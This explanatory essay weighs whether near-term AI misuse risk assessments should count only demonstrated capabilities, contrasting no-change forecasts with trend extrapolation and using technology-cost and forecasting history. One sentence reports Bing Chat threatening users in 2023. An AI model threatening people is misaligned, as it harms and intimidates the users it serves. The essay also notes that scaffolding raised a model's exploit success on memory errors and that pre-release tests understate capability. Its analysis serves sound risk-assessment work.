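# Should near-term AI risk assessments be restricted to currently demonstrated capabilities?

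## The question and the positions on it

A near-term AI risk assessment is a judgement about what people could do with AI systems over the coming months or years, and what damage might follow. Governments commission these assessments to decide what to defend, and AI companies write them before releasing a model. The concern here is misuse, such as using an AI system to break into computers, run a fraud or make a weapon. The period an assessment covers is its assessment window, here from a few months to about three years. AI systems change within that time, so the assessor needs a rule for which capabilities to count. One option is to count only demonstrated capabilities, meaning what an existing AI system has already done, in a test or in the world, under stated conditions. The other is to also count what systems will probably be able to do before the window closes.

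### How the rule changes the answer

A measure of AI progress in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference. The report is a synthesis of research with more than 100 expert contributors and advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The measure, called the time horizon, is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Researchers tested AI systems on 170 research and software tasks, from quick bug fixes to features that take a programmer days. At a 50% success rate, the time horizon grew from a few seconds in 2019 to 2.5 hours in 2025, doubling about every seven months.

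Suppose an official starts from a horizon of 2.5 hours and must forecast what AI systems will manage 35 months later. Present-capability anchoring assesses that future period as if capabilities will stay at the level demonstrated today. Its statistical form is the no-change forecast, which uses the latest observed value as the prediction, in this case 2.5 hours. Trend extrapolation continues the past rate of change. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it will be 2.5 × 2^(*t*/7) hours after *t* months. After 35 months it will have doubled five times, to 80 hours, or two working weeks. A damped trend is an extrapolation whose rate of change shrinks over time. If each seven-month step brings only 0.8 times as many doublings as the step before, the five steps add up to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41, or about 3.4 doublings, and the forecast is 26 hours. The factor of 0.8 is arbitrary and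 only illustrates the shape of the trend.

| Months ahead | No-change forecast | Damped trend | Trend extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.5 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| 21 | 2.5 hours | 14 hours | 20 hours |
| 35 | 2.5 hours | 26 hours | 80 hours |

The highest and lowest answers differ by a factor of two at seven months and by a factor of 32 at 35 months, so the length of the window matters about as much as the rule.

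Bengio and colleagues adopt four scenarios for AI in 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Three of them resemble these forecasts. Progress may stall, as the speed of passenger aircraft did at around 500 knots after rising from 1930 to 1960. It may slow, as the discovery of antibiotics did after the 1960s. Or it may continue, like the computing power of chips, which doubled about every two years for five decades. If it continues, AI systems in 2030 carry out many digital tasks that would take a person a month. Going from 2.5 hours to a working month of 160 hours takes six doublings, or three and a half years, so this scenario is close to plain extrapolation. In the fourth scenario, progress accelerates, as it did in DNA sequencing between 2000 and 2020, so it could also exceed the trend.

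The OECD analysis treats all four scenarios for AI progress as plausible. Restricting a risk assessment to currently demonstrated capabilities is therefore itself a forecast, because it amounts to choosing the scenario in which progress stalls, starting on the day of the assessment.

### What counts as demonstrated

Even the starting value is open to dispute. The 2.5-hour figure is for tasks that systems complete half the time, and at an 80% success rate the tasks are much shorter. Elsewhere, Bengio and colleagues say that AI agents reliably complete programming tasks of about half an hour. At the growth rate they give, going from half an hour to 2.5 hours would take about 16 months.

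Measured capability also depends on how a model is tested. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows in CyberSecEval 2, a public test. Buffer overflows are a common kind of memory error that lets an intruder take over a program. Project Naptime, a separate effort, then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software through which a model uses tools and works through a problem. Without any retraining, the score rose to 71% with one attempt and 100% with several. An assessor who had recorded 5% as the demonstrated capability would have underestimated what the model could already do.

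A public test demonstrates a capability only in the weakest sense. A testing team can go further by using a version of the model without safeguards, training it for the task and paying for many attempts. An amateur with a public chatbot will probably not match that, but a state or a skilled user of an open-weight model might. An open-weight model's internal parameters are free to download, and its safeguards are easier to remove.

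Some capabilities exist before the public can test for them. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that OpenAI first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, to allow time to assess its capabilities, and released it to the public on July 9, 2026. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their cyber capabilities.

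In the strictest sense, a capability is demonstrated only when attackers have been seen using it. AI companies have reported criminal and state-associated groups using their tools in cyber operations, but this kind of evidence arrives last and covers only attacks that someone noticed. An assessor who accepts nothing else is only documenting past incidents. A looser standard also accepts tests of unreleased models with the safeguards off. These tests show what attackers may have some months later, so limiting a short-term assessment to demonstrated capabilities then leaves out rather little. Anyone who proposes the restriction needs to say which standard they mean.

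### Capability, use and harm

An assessment may predict what AI systems can do, whether attackers will use them for it, and how much harm will result. Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others. There is evidence of capability from a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and evidence of use from criminal groups that use AI in their operations. On harm, Bengio and colleagues say it remains uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. They also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world.

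Biology has the same gap between test scores and real-world risk. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, yet a would-be attacker would still need equipment, controlled materials and practical skill. Researchers want to know the uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with AI than with the tools they already had, but a test score alone cannot measure it.

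*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the missing steps require mapping the pathways from a hazard to a harm, then estimating how likely and how severe each one is. Nuclear engineers have done this since the 1970s by breaking a reactor accident into component failures and giving each a probability. The method depends on listing the failures in advance, which is hard for a general-purpose system working in open-ended settings. Cybersecurity has a simpler method that combines how often attacks come, how vulnerable the target is and how large the loss would be, but its designers assumed human attackers with fairly stable habits. There is no agreed best method for AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls existing frameworks for anticipating misuse immature.

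A doubling of the time horizon every seven months therefore does not justify predicting a doubling of break-ins, because use lags behind capability by widely varying amounts. Coding assistants spread among programmers within one to four years of release, while diagnostic systems that work in research often need three to five more years to reach hospitals. Criminals do not wait for regulatory approval, so their lag may be closer to the programmers' than to the hospitals', though this is conjecture.

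### The case for restriction

Two Princeton researchers, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), make a careful argument against acting on forecasts in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They discuss the probability that AI will cause human extinction, a far larger event than misuse over the next three years. They write that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, as car insurers do, or by deducing it from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroid impacts. Forecasters of extinction from AI have neither, so they must rely on personal judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster, a person with training and skill in general forecasting, gave 0.38%. The tournament lasted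 months, but few participants changed their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions cannot show whose forecasts of rare events to trust. In their example, one forecaster always reports the true probability. Another does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she overstates every very rare risk, sometimes enormously. The floor affects only about one event in a hundred, and on those events it worsens her score by on the order of a hundredth of a point under the usual logarithmic scoring rule. Her average score is therefore worse by around a ten-thousandth of a point. Chance variation in an average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so it takes something like a hundred million forecasts to detect the difference. Under the Brier score, which squares the error, it takes about a trillion.

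Supporters of restricting assessments to demonstrated capabilities also argue that, to act legitimately, a government that limits what people may do, for instance by forbidding the open release of models, must give them reasons they can examine, and that an expert's hunch is a poor reason.

Most of this does not apply to short-term forecasts of capability, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept. They call forecasting milestones such as benchmark scores "more achievable and meaningful", since such events recur and skill at predicting them can be measured. A forecast of the time horizon 21 months ahead can be checked after 21 months, and the forecaster can then try again. Their doubt about what the milestones mean still applies. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the number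 but think it matters little, because the question defines parity by performance on graduate exams.

Their argument is much stronger against numerical forecasts of harm than against extrapolating capability. One reader of the essay also asked how they could be sure that restricting AI development would raise the risk if the forecasts are so poor. The same objection applies to anchoring, because a forecast of no change needs a track record as much as any other.

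In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) wants governments to wait for evidence of marginal risk, meaning risk that AI adds beyond existing computer systems and that existing policy cannot handle. Martin Casado is a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias," he said, according to Fortune (2024). The early internet met this test when worms appeared and governments had to change how they thought about security. Until research establishes what risk AI adds, he argues, decades of existing law already cover it, and new rules are likely to address the wrong problems.

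Casado cites two false alarms, which are assessments that overstate a risk and lead people to adopt protection they do not need. Many people called GPT-2, an early OpenAI text generator, too dangerous to release. Far stronger models have since been in use for years, and he says they have had minimal effect on the threat landscape. There were also loud warnings about deepfakes before the 2024 US presidential election, but he knows of no meaningful example of deepfakes skewing the result.

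Both examples are fair, but they concern systems that already existed. GPT-2 could already write passable text when people began to worry about it, and forgers could make deepfakes well before the election. The feared use or harm did not follow. An assessor restricted to demonstrated capabilities could have raised either alarm, so the two cases are a reason for caution about inferring harm from capability and have little bearing on trend extrapolation. Assessing marginal risk doesn't require waiting for a capability to be demonstrated either. It means comparing AI with older tools, and an assessor can attempt that comparison for next year's systems too, though with less confidence.

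### The case against restriction

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote Casado, as well as Narayanan and Kapoor, and respond that the available evidence is a skewed sample of the risks. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, Microsoft patched the fault and never published a report on it. Researchers favour effects that are easy to measure. A record without accidents may also be weak evidence of safety, since the space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. They also note that tobacco and fossil fuel interests delayed regulation for years by calling for more evidence.

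Casper and colleagues' remedy depends on distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it through requirements such as registering large models, assessing risks and reporting incidents. They grant that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those produce the evidence. They list fifteen such measures. If a registration threshold catches the wrong company, that company has to do some extra paperwork. In response to the objection that the information might lead to heavier regulation later, they say this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers.

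This proposal is closer to Casado's than the tone of either side suggests. He wants thorough research on marginal risk, which requires someone to collect the data. The historical parallels are weaker. In 1965 the tobacco industry disputed evidence about smoking that already existed, but nobody can have evidence about how an AI system that does not yet exist will behave. The *Challenger* example applies to any technology that has not yet had a disaster, including those that never will, so it supports looking harder for risks but doesn't help an assessor judge how worried to be.

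Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the technical objection to anchoring risk assessments to demonstrated capabilities. A test can show that a system is able to do something, but not that it is unable, because better scaffolding or further training may bring the ability out, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo. Demonstrated capability is therefore a lower bound on what present systems can do, and defenders have to prepare for capabilities that exceed it by an unknown margin.

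Later models are harder still to assess. Developers look for precursor capabilities, easier skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and hope the gap between the two is long enough to act in. But the gap may be shorter than the interval between tests, or a single advance may produce both at once.

If tests of existing models cannot reliably forecast the capabilities of later ones, extrapolating from past test scores is also questionable. A partial answer is that, as Bengio and colleagues note, overall performance improves steadily even though specific abilities can appear abruptly. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. An assessor can therefore extrapolate a broad measure such as the time horizon with some confidence and still be unable to predict when a particular skill will arrive. Even the broad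 trends may break down beyond the range observed so far.

Barnett and Thiergart also concede that, for misuse, sufficiently thorough testing of a finished model could catch a dangerous capability in time for the developer to add protections or withhold the model. The best argument for restriction is probably that developers can test every model thoroughly before release and act on the results. Whether this works depends on how long protective measures take to put in place. A company can postpone a launch at once, but replacing vulnerable software across a country's hospitals takes far longer, so a warning that comes only when the model is finished may be too late. The approach also assumes that every developer tests this thoroughly and that nobody steals the model first.

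### The evidence dilemma and a middle position

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which AI systems change quickly but evidence about their risks appears slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The second error is a missed warning, meaning that an assessment puts a risk too low and protection comes too late. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they call contingency planning across several scenarios essential, which rules out planning only for the no-change forecast.

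*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes a middle position. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for expert advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and the report followed in June 2025. Five of its contributors, including Fei-Fei Li and Rishi Bommasani, had signed the 2024 call for evidence-based policy that Casper and colleagues criticise. The report keeps marginal risk at the centre, but accepts historical comparison, modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence alongside observed harm. It points out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm.

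The nuclear example gives Bommasani and colleagues limited support, because that prediction rests on physics, and Narayanan and Kapoor find no similarly reliable theory for AI. Companies' warnings about their own next models are better evidence. In February 2025 Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude 3.7 that there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stricter safeguards against help with weapons. In May the company added those safeguards to Claude Opus 4. An assessment confined to what Claude 3.7 had demonstrated would have been out of date in three months. Still, Anthropic had not established that the new model was dangerous, only that it could not rule out the need for the safeguards.

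How often each rule goes wrong is an empirical matter, and past forecasts offer a way to check. In a hindcast, an analyst gives a forecasting rule only the data available at some past date and scores it on what followed. Few historical episodes allow a test that clean, but the same four questions apply to all of them, from American estimates of the Soviet bomb to recent British assessments of AI and cyber attack:

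- What had anyone demonstrated at the time, and under what conditions?
- What did a no-change forecast imply for the rest of the window?
- What did the trend imply, plain or damped?
- What happened?

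## The falling costs of 62 technologies, and of solar power

Technology costs are the best-documented data for comparing no-change forecasts with trend forecasts. Industries and governments have recorded the yearly cost of a transistor, a tonne of aluminium or a watt of solar capacity, often for decades, so an analyst can test both kinds of forecast against past data thousands of times. Costs are very different from dangers, and these forecasts cover years, while an AI risk assessment may cover months. But the data show how large the errors of a trend forecast usually are, and they support a simple rule for when a no-change forecast does better.

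### Six formulas for falling costs

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected 10 to 39 years of annual costs and production volumes for each of 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium, transistors and solar panels. They adjusted costs for inflation and included a technology only if its data had no gaps and the unit kept the same function throughout. They then tested six published formulas that predict unit cost from time *t*, the current year's production *q*, cumulative production *x*, or some combination. The formulas' other terms are constants fitted to each technology.

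| Formula | Unit cost |
|---|---|
| Moore | *B* e^(−*at*) |
| Wright | *B* *x*^(−*w*) |
| Wright, lagged one year | *B* (*x* − *q*)^(−*w*) |
| Goddard | *B* *q*^(−*s*) |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | *B* *q*^(−*s*) (*x* − *q*)^(−*w*) |
| Nordhaus | *B* e^(−*at*) *x*^(−*w*) |

The general form of Moore's law extends Gordon Moore's 1965 observation about computer chips to all technologies. Under it, costs fall by a fixed percentage every year, whatever anyone does. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Economists often interpret this as learning by doing. Goddard's formula attributes the fall to economies of scale alone.

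Nagy and colleagues ran a hindcast from every possible starting year and scored each prediction by the logarithm of the ratio between actual and predicted cost. They dropped Nordhaus's formula because it fitted past data well but predicted badly, a sign that it had too many adjustable constants. They compared the other five formulas using 37,745 prediction errors.

Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's formula did worse over short horizons, while the Sinclair formula and, to a lesser extent, Moore's law did worse over long ones. All these differences were small. When the error is measured in powers of ten, its square root began between 0.16 and 0.19 for every formula and grew by about 0.025 a year. A typical forecast was therefore off by about 15% after three years and by a factor of 1.5 after ten. The errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as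 between formulas.

Devendra Sahal showed in 1979 that if cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate *g* while cost falls exponentially at a rate *a*, both laws describe the same curve, with *w* = *a*/*g*. Production did grow roughly exponentially for almost every technology in the database, which explains the near-tie. The narrow lead of Wright's law overstates how well it would forecast in practice, because the formula predicts the cost at a given level of production, and a real forecaster would have to predict the production too.

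However, none of the six formulas is a no-change forecast. The hindcasts show that trends predict costs tolerably well, but comparing them with anchoring requires a model of how forecast errors arise.

### Cost as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the log cost *y* changes by a constant amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock *n* whose standard deviation σ measures the technology's volatility:

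*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + μ + *n*(*t*)

In this model, shocks are permanent. If a silicon shortage raises the price of solar panels this year, next year's forecast starts from the higher price. Nagy and colleagues had instead fitted a line through all past data, a method that assumes costs return to the line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short horizons.

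Each forecast starts from the latest cost and continues the average of the last *m* yearly changes, which is the estimated drift. Forecasts τ years ahead can be wrong both because future shocks accumulate and because any error in the estimated drift is multiplied by τ.

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant decline. For the remaining 53 they made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, estimating each technology's drift from only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the forecast horizon at the predicted rate, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they would be if each year's shock were independent of the last. A year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Once they allowed for this, a single error distribution fitted technologies as different as milk and DNA sequencing.

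Forecasts based on longer histories had smaller errors, and the errors shrank by about as much as the model predicts for a constant drift. If drifts had changed often, old data would have been misleading. For horizons beyond eleven years, there was some evidence that progress was slower than forecast, which slightly supports damping long extrapolations.

### When the trend beats no change

The same model gives the expected error of anchoring. Suppose the true drift is μ and a forecaster predicts that the cost will stay where it is. After τ years the forecast misses by μτ plus the sum of τ shocks. The shocks average zero and each adds σ² to the expected square, so the expected squared error is:

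No change: σ²τ + μ²τ²

A forecaster who uses the trend removes most of the μτ term but has to estimate the drift. The estimate equals the true drift plus the average of *m* past shocks, and that average has a variance of σ²/*m*. Past and future shocks are independent, so the two errors simply add:

Trend: σ²τ + σ²τ²/*m*

The term σ²τ appears in both expressions because future shocks are unpredictable under either rule. Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves τ²(μ² − σ²/*m*). This is positive whenever |μ| is greater than σ/√*m*, and the trend then has the smaller expected error. A longer horizon widens the gap in expected error but doesn't change which rule is better.

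For solar modules, for example, Farmer and Lafond give a drift of −0.10, a fall in cost of about 10% a year, and a volatility of 0.15, based on 33 yearly changes. The threshold σ/√*m* is 0.15/√33, or 0.026, and the drift is almost four times that in size.

| Years ahead | Squared error, no change | Squared error, trend | Typical miss, no change | Typical miss, trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033 | 0.023 | factor of 1.2 | factor of 1.2 |
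| 3 | 0.158 | 0.074 | factor of 1.5 | factor of 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.225 | 0.293 | factor of 3.0 | factor of 1.7 |

The forecaster's choice of rule hardly matters over one year. Anchoring doubles the squared error over three years, about the longest assessment window considered here, and quadruples it over ten.

The two possible mistakes in choosing a rule are not equally serious. If a cost has no drift, the trend forecast fits noise, but its squared error exceeds that of the no-change forecast only by the fraction τ/*m*, which is 9% for a three-year forecast from 33 yearly changes. With six yearly changes it is 50%, so a short history is a reason for caution. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from the same noisy data, and the estimate will exceed the threshold about one time in three even if the cost has no drift.

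When the history is short, a forecaster can shrink the estimated drift. In this model the best multiplier is μ²/(μ² + σ²/*m*), which is 0.94 for solar modules with 33 yearly changes and 0.69 with five. This is a similar compromise to a damped trend, except that it reduces the rate by the same proportion at every horizon.

The derivation assumes that shocks are independent from year to year and that the drift is constant. Allowing for the dependence between years that Farmer and Lafond found raises the threshold by a factor of about 1.4, to 0.036 for solar modules, which is still far below the actual drift.

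A change in the drift is more serious. Suppose the rate of progress drops to a fraction *f* of its old value on the day of the forecast. Apart from shocks and estimation error, the no-change forecast then misses by *f*μτ and the trend forecast by (1 − *f*)μτ. The trend forecast still has the smaller expected error if *f* is greater than ½ + σ²/(2*m*μ²), which is 0.53 for solar modules. The no-change forecast therefore becomes the better rule only if progress immediately slows to about half its old pace.

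The same arithmetic applies to the AI time horizon, whose seven-month doubling time is a drift of 1.19 a year in logarithms. With the six yearly changes from 2019 to 2025, noise alone would make a no-change forecast more accurate than extrapolating the trend only if σ exceeded 2.9, meaning that a typical shock multiplied or divided the horizon by 18 within a year. A series that erratic would hardly look like a trend. An argument that anchoring is more accurate therefore has to assume a sharp slowdown, with the doubling time rising from seven months to roughly fourteen or more. The calculation treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, but someone deciding what to defend may consider one worse than the other.

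### The solar outlooks and what was built

Forecasters of solar power had a long and fairly steady cost trend to draw on. In 2013 dollars, a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. The most influential projections nevertheless assumed that growth in solar power was about to stop.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* each year. The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra plotted the solar projections from successive outlooks on one chart, which pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reproduced. According to Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the agency raised its starting point every year to match the latest installations, then projected that yearly installations would stay at about that level.

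The International Energy Agency's 2015 outlook is typical. pv magazine's *IEA talks energy transition but still low balls future growth* (2015) reported that the world installed 130 gigawatts of renewable capacity in 2014, and that in the agency's central scenario it would add 144 gigawatts a year through 2040. ScienceAlert reported that the agency projected in early 2016 that the world would add 50 gigawatts of solar capacity a year. The agency's 2018 outlook projected that yearly solar additions would decline until 2035.

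The world installed 593 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024, almost twelve times the early-2016 figure. Writing in pv magazine, Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland compare this with the agency's 2022 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions by 2050, which has the highest solar capacity of the scenarios from 1993 to 2022 that they reviewed. Yearly additions in that scenario peak at 657 gigawatts in 2040.

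The agency assumed that solar capacity would keep growing by its current annual amount, not that it would stop growing. An AI assessor who did the same would add a fixed number of hours to the time horizon every year. Present-capability anchoring is stricter and would have produced a worse forecast, because it would have assumed no new panels.

The questions and answers published with the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2020* (2020) state that the outlook "is not, and has never been, a forecast". Past projections reflected the policies that governments had adopted or proposed at the time, and later policies changed the outcome, above all in China, which greatly strengthened its solar targets after 2007. pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics* reports that Fatih Birol, the agency's executive director, gave a similar explanation in 2015, saying that the projections were based on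 the government support in place at the time. The IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) repeats that none of the scenarios is a forecast.

This is a fair account of what a scenario means, since a statement about what follows from today's policies isn't refuted when the policies change. But Koomey finds the scenarios hard to defend even as projections of current policy. The cost of solar equipment has fallen by 20–25% with every doubling of cumulative production, so two more decades of installations at a constant rate would make it considerably cheaper, which should increase sales. And if policy caused the past growth, it is unclear why growth should stop when the same policies continue.

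The agency's explicit forecasts of renewable capacity have also needed large upward revisions. Carbon Brief's *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision* found that the 2022 growth forecast was 28% higher than the 2021 forecast and 76% higher than the 2020 forecast. The agency attributed the 2022 revision to the energy crisis and new policies. Greenpeace's projections were also too low, according to Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated*, so hostility to solar power cannot fully explain low projections. The agency's outlook had changed considerably by 2024. Evans and Viisainen (2024) report in *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* that it then projected solar generation would quadruple by 2030.

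One could defend an AI risk assessment limited to demonstrated capabilities in the same way, but readers with no other estimate to plan from would probably treat it as a forecast anyway.

### Experts against cost models

Forecasters also underestimated how quickly solar costs would fall. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of the yearly fall in the investment cost of solar systems between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from nine teams running the large models of energy and the economy that inform climate policy. The projected falls averaged 2.6% a year and all were below 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year.

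The table compounds these rates over the decade. The trend row uses the long-run decline in module prices of about 10% a year. That average includes the first few years of the decade, so the row only approximates a forecast made when the decade began.

| Basis of the forecast | System cost in 2020, if 2010 = 100 |
|---|---|
| No change | 100 |
| Average of the 2,905 projections | 77 |
| Long-run trend | 35 |
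| Actual cost | 20 |

The no-change forecast is five times too high, the average projection almost four times, and the trend almost twice. Way and colleagues say a forecast published in 2010, using Wright's law, came far closer to the 2020 cost than any of the model or IEA projections of the time. The models overestimated costs partly because many included a floor below which solar costs could not fall, and actual costs repeatedly fell below it.

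Way and colleagues forecast costs with a probabilistic version of Wright's law. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Lafond, Bailey and colleagues had worked out the errors of this method. When Way and colleagues applied it to past data for solar, wind and batteries, most later costs fell within its 95% ranges. However, these hindcasts used the number of panels, turbines and batteries that companies later installed, so they tested the link between production and cost but not the forecasting of production.

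Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared expert forecasts with such models in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They checked forecasts for six energy technologies, made as much as ten years earlier, against actual costs in 2019. The experts had given a central estimate and a range of probable costs, and the researchers produced equivalent ranges with four versions of Moore's and Wright's laws. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' central estimates were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account by CMCC, a climate research centre with ties to the study.

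Both methods still overestimated costs for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues suggest that policy and market changes across the energy sector sped up progress in all of them at once. That makes the six results less independent than they look, and the researchers warn against concluding that models beat experts in general.

The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir gives a social reason for the experts' caution. "Experts risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in ten years, he told Quartz, even though solar costs had fallen that fast. He also warned that prices could hit floors as they fell, and they did rise in early 2021 when polysilicon became expensive. Experts may be more useful when asked a different question. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes work by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts to rate how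 complex a technology's components were and how much customisation they needed, then derived cost ranges from how similar technologies had developed. For solar thermal power, onshore wind and solar panels, the ranges overlapped with 83–100% of the actual costs.

### From costs to capabilities

Costs fall gradually, but an official assessing misuse often wants to know whether AI systems will cross a threshold, such as being able to break into a defended network without human help. A forecast that predicts a cost well can still be poor at predicting when the cost will reach a given level. With the solar figures, a trend forecast three years ahead has a typical error of 0.27 in logarithms, which is 2.7 years of progress at a drift of 0.10 a year. A forecaster who expects modules to reach a certain price in three years could therefore easily see it happen almost immediately or only after nearly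 six. The timing is less uncertain when progress is fast relative to its volatility. Forecasting when a threshold will be crossed also requires knowing where it falls on the measured scale, and nobody has established what time horizon an AI system needs to break into a given network.

The selection of technologies also favours those whose costs follow a trend. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data, and a product that stalled early or never found buyers is unlikely to have that much. In Farmer and Lafond's collection, 53 of 66 technologies had become significantly cheaper. Way and colleagues, by contrast, write that the inflation-adjusted costs of the "vast majority" of technologies have stayed roughly constant. Coal costs about what it did in 1890, and nuclear electricity has become more expensive.

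Farmer and Lafond's decision to drop the other 13 technologies matters even more for the comparison between the two rules. They kept a technology only if its average decline was large compared with σ/√*m*, calculated over the whole series, including the years they went on to forecast. The trend beats no change under nearly the same condition, so the comparison was bound to favour the trend for the 53 technologies they kept. Their hindcasts are good evidence about the size of forecast errors for technologies that keep improving, but they can't be used to estimate how often a technology that has been improving will stop.

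Few other studies fill the gap. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) searched for research that extrapolated technology trends and found 5,498 records. Only 25 studies passed their screening, which required a clear description of the data and methods and a test against data withheld from the forecaster. A fairer test of extrapolation would use forecasts recorded before anyone knew which technologies would keep improving, such as those made in 1967 for the year 2000.

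## Predictions made in 1967 for the year 2000, and trends that stopped

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*. The book lists 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century, from home computers and pocket telephones to programmed dreams and artificial moons that would light large areas at night. Kahn and Wiener chose these innovations without knowing which would succeed, whereas Nagy and colleagues could test only technologies with long unbroken records.

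### Scoring the 100 predictions

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to judge the list. Each expert rated every prediction separately on a five-point scale, which Muehlhauser (2016) describes in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. Predictions that had come true were rated 1 if remarkable and 2 if good, those that might still come true were rated 3, and failures were rated 4 or 5. A prediction counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% of the predictions met that standard. The panel gave its best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and lasers. It gave its worst to human hibernation, excavation with nuclear explosives, and inexpensive ground-based missile defence.

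The number of correct predictions depends on how strictly a judge reads the wording. Hines, a futurist who had worked with Albright, reviewed the list himself and found that 49% had clearly occurred and another 25% had come close. Rantanen (2007) counted only about 20 of the 100 as correct.

Kahn and Wiener were far more confident than any of these scores justify. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates that these innovations were very likely. Muehlhauser thinks they meant this, although one could read it loosely because they also denied that the book was an attempt to predict. His reason is that they put the odds for a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations at between one in six and five in six, so the odds for the main list must have been above five in six.

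No one polled other experts in 1967, so the 1967 predictions can't be compared with another forecast from the time, but they can be compared with a no-change forecast. Taken strictly, that forecast gives each innovation a 0% chance of arriving by 2000. The table compares its Brier score, where lower is better, with the scores from giving every innovation a 90% chance or a 50% chance. The last column shows an illustrative field in which 40% of predictions came true.

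| Forecast for every innovation | Whole list, 45% came true | Computing and communications, 80% | Field with 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| No change (0%) | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Over the whole list, the confident futurist and the forecaster who expected nothing new do equally badly, and tossing a coin beats both. This is a poor result for long-range technological optimism, though the results differ greatly between fields.

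### Why computing was different

Albright sorted the predictions into nine fields. About 80% of the predictions in computing and communications were right. Half or fewer were right in the other eight fields: infrastructure and transport, health, materials, defence, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle.

He attributes this to the underlying components, which were already becoming steadily more capable in 1967 while their costs fell. More capable components made more complex applications possible. Cheaper components made experimenting cheaper, so more people could learn the technology and contribute to it, which kept the trend going. He advises forecasters to look for other technologies with this kind of feedback loop.

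The economist John Kay similarly argued in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) that anyone who had projected the pace of progress in transport, materials and drugs from 1966 would have expected far more than happened. They would have expected too little only in electronics. Some predictions also failed for reasons unrelated to capability. Kay wrote that automated department stores were technically feasible, but people did not want them.

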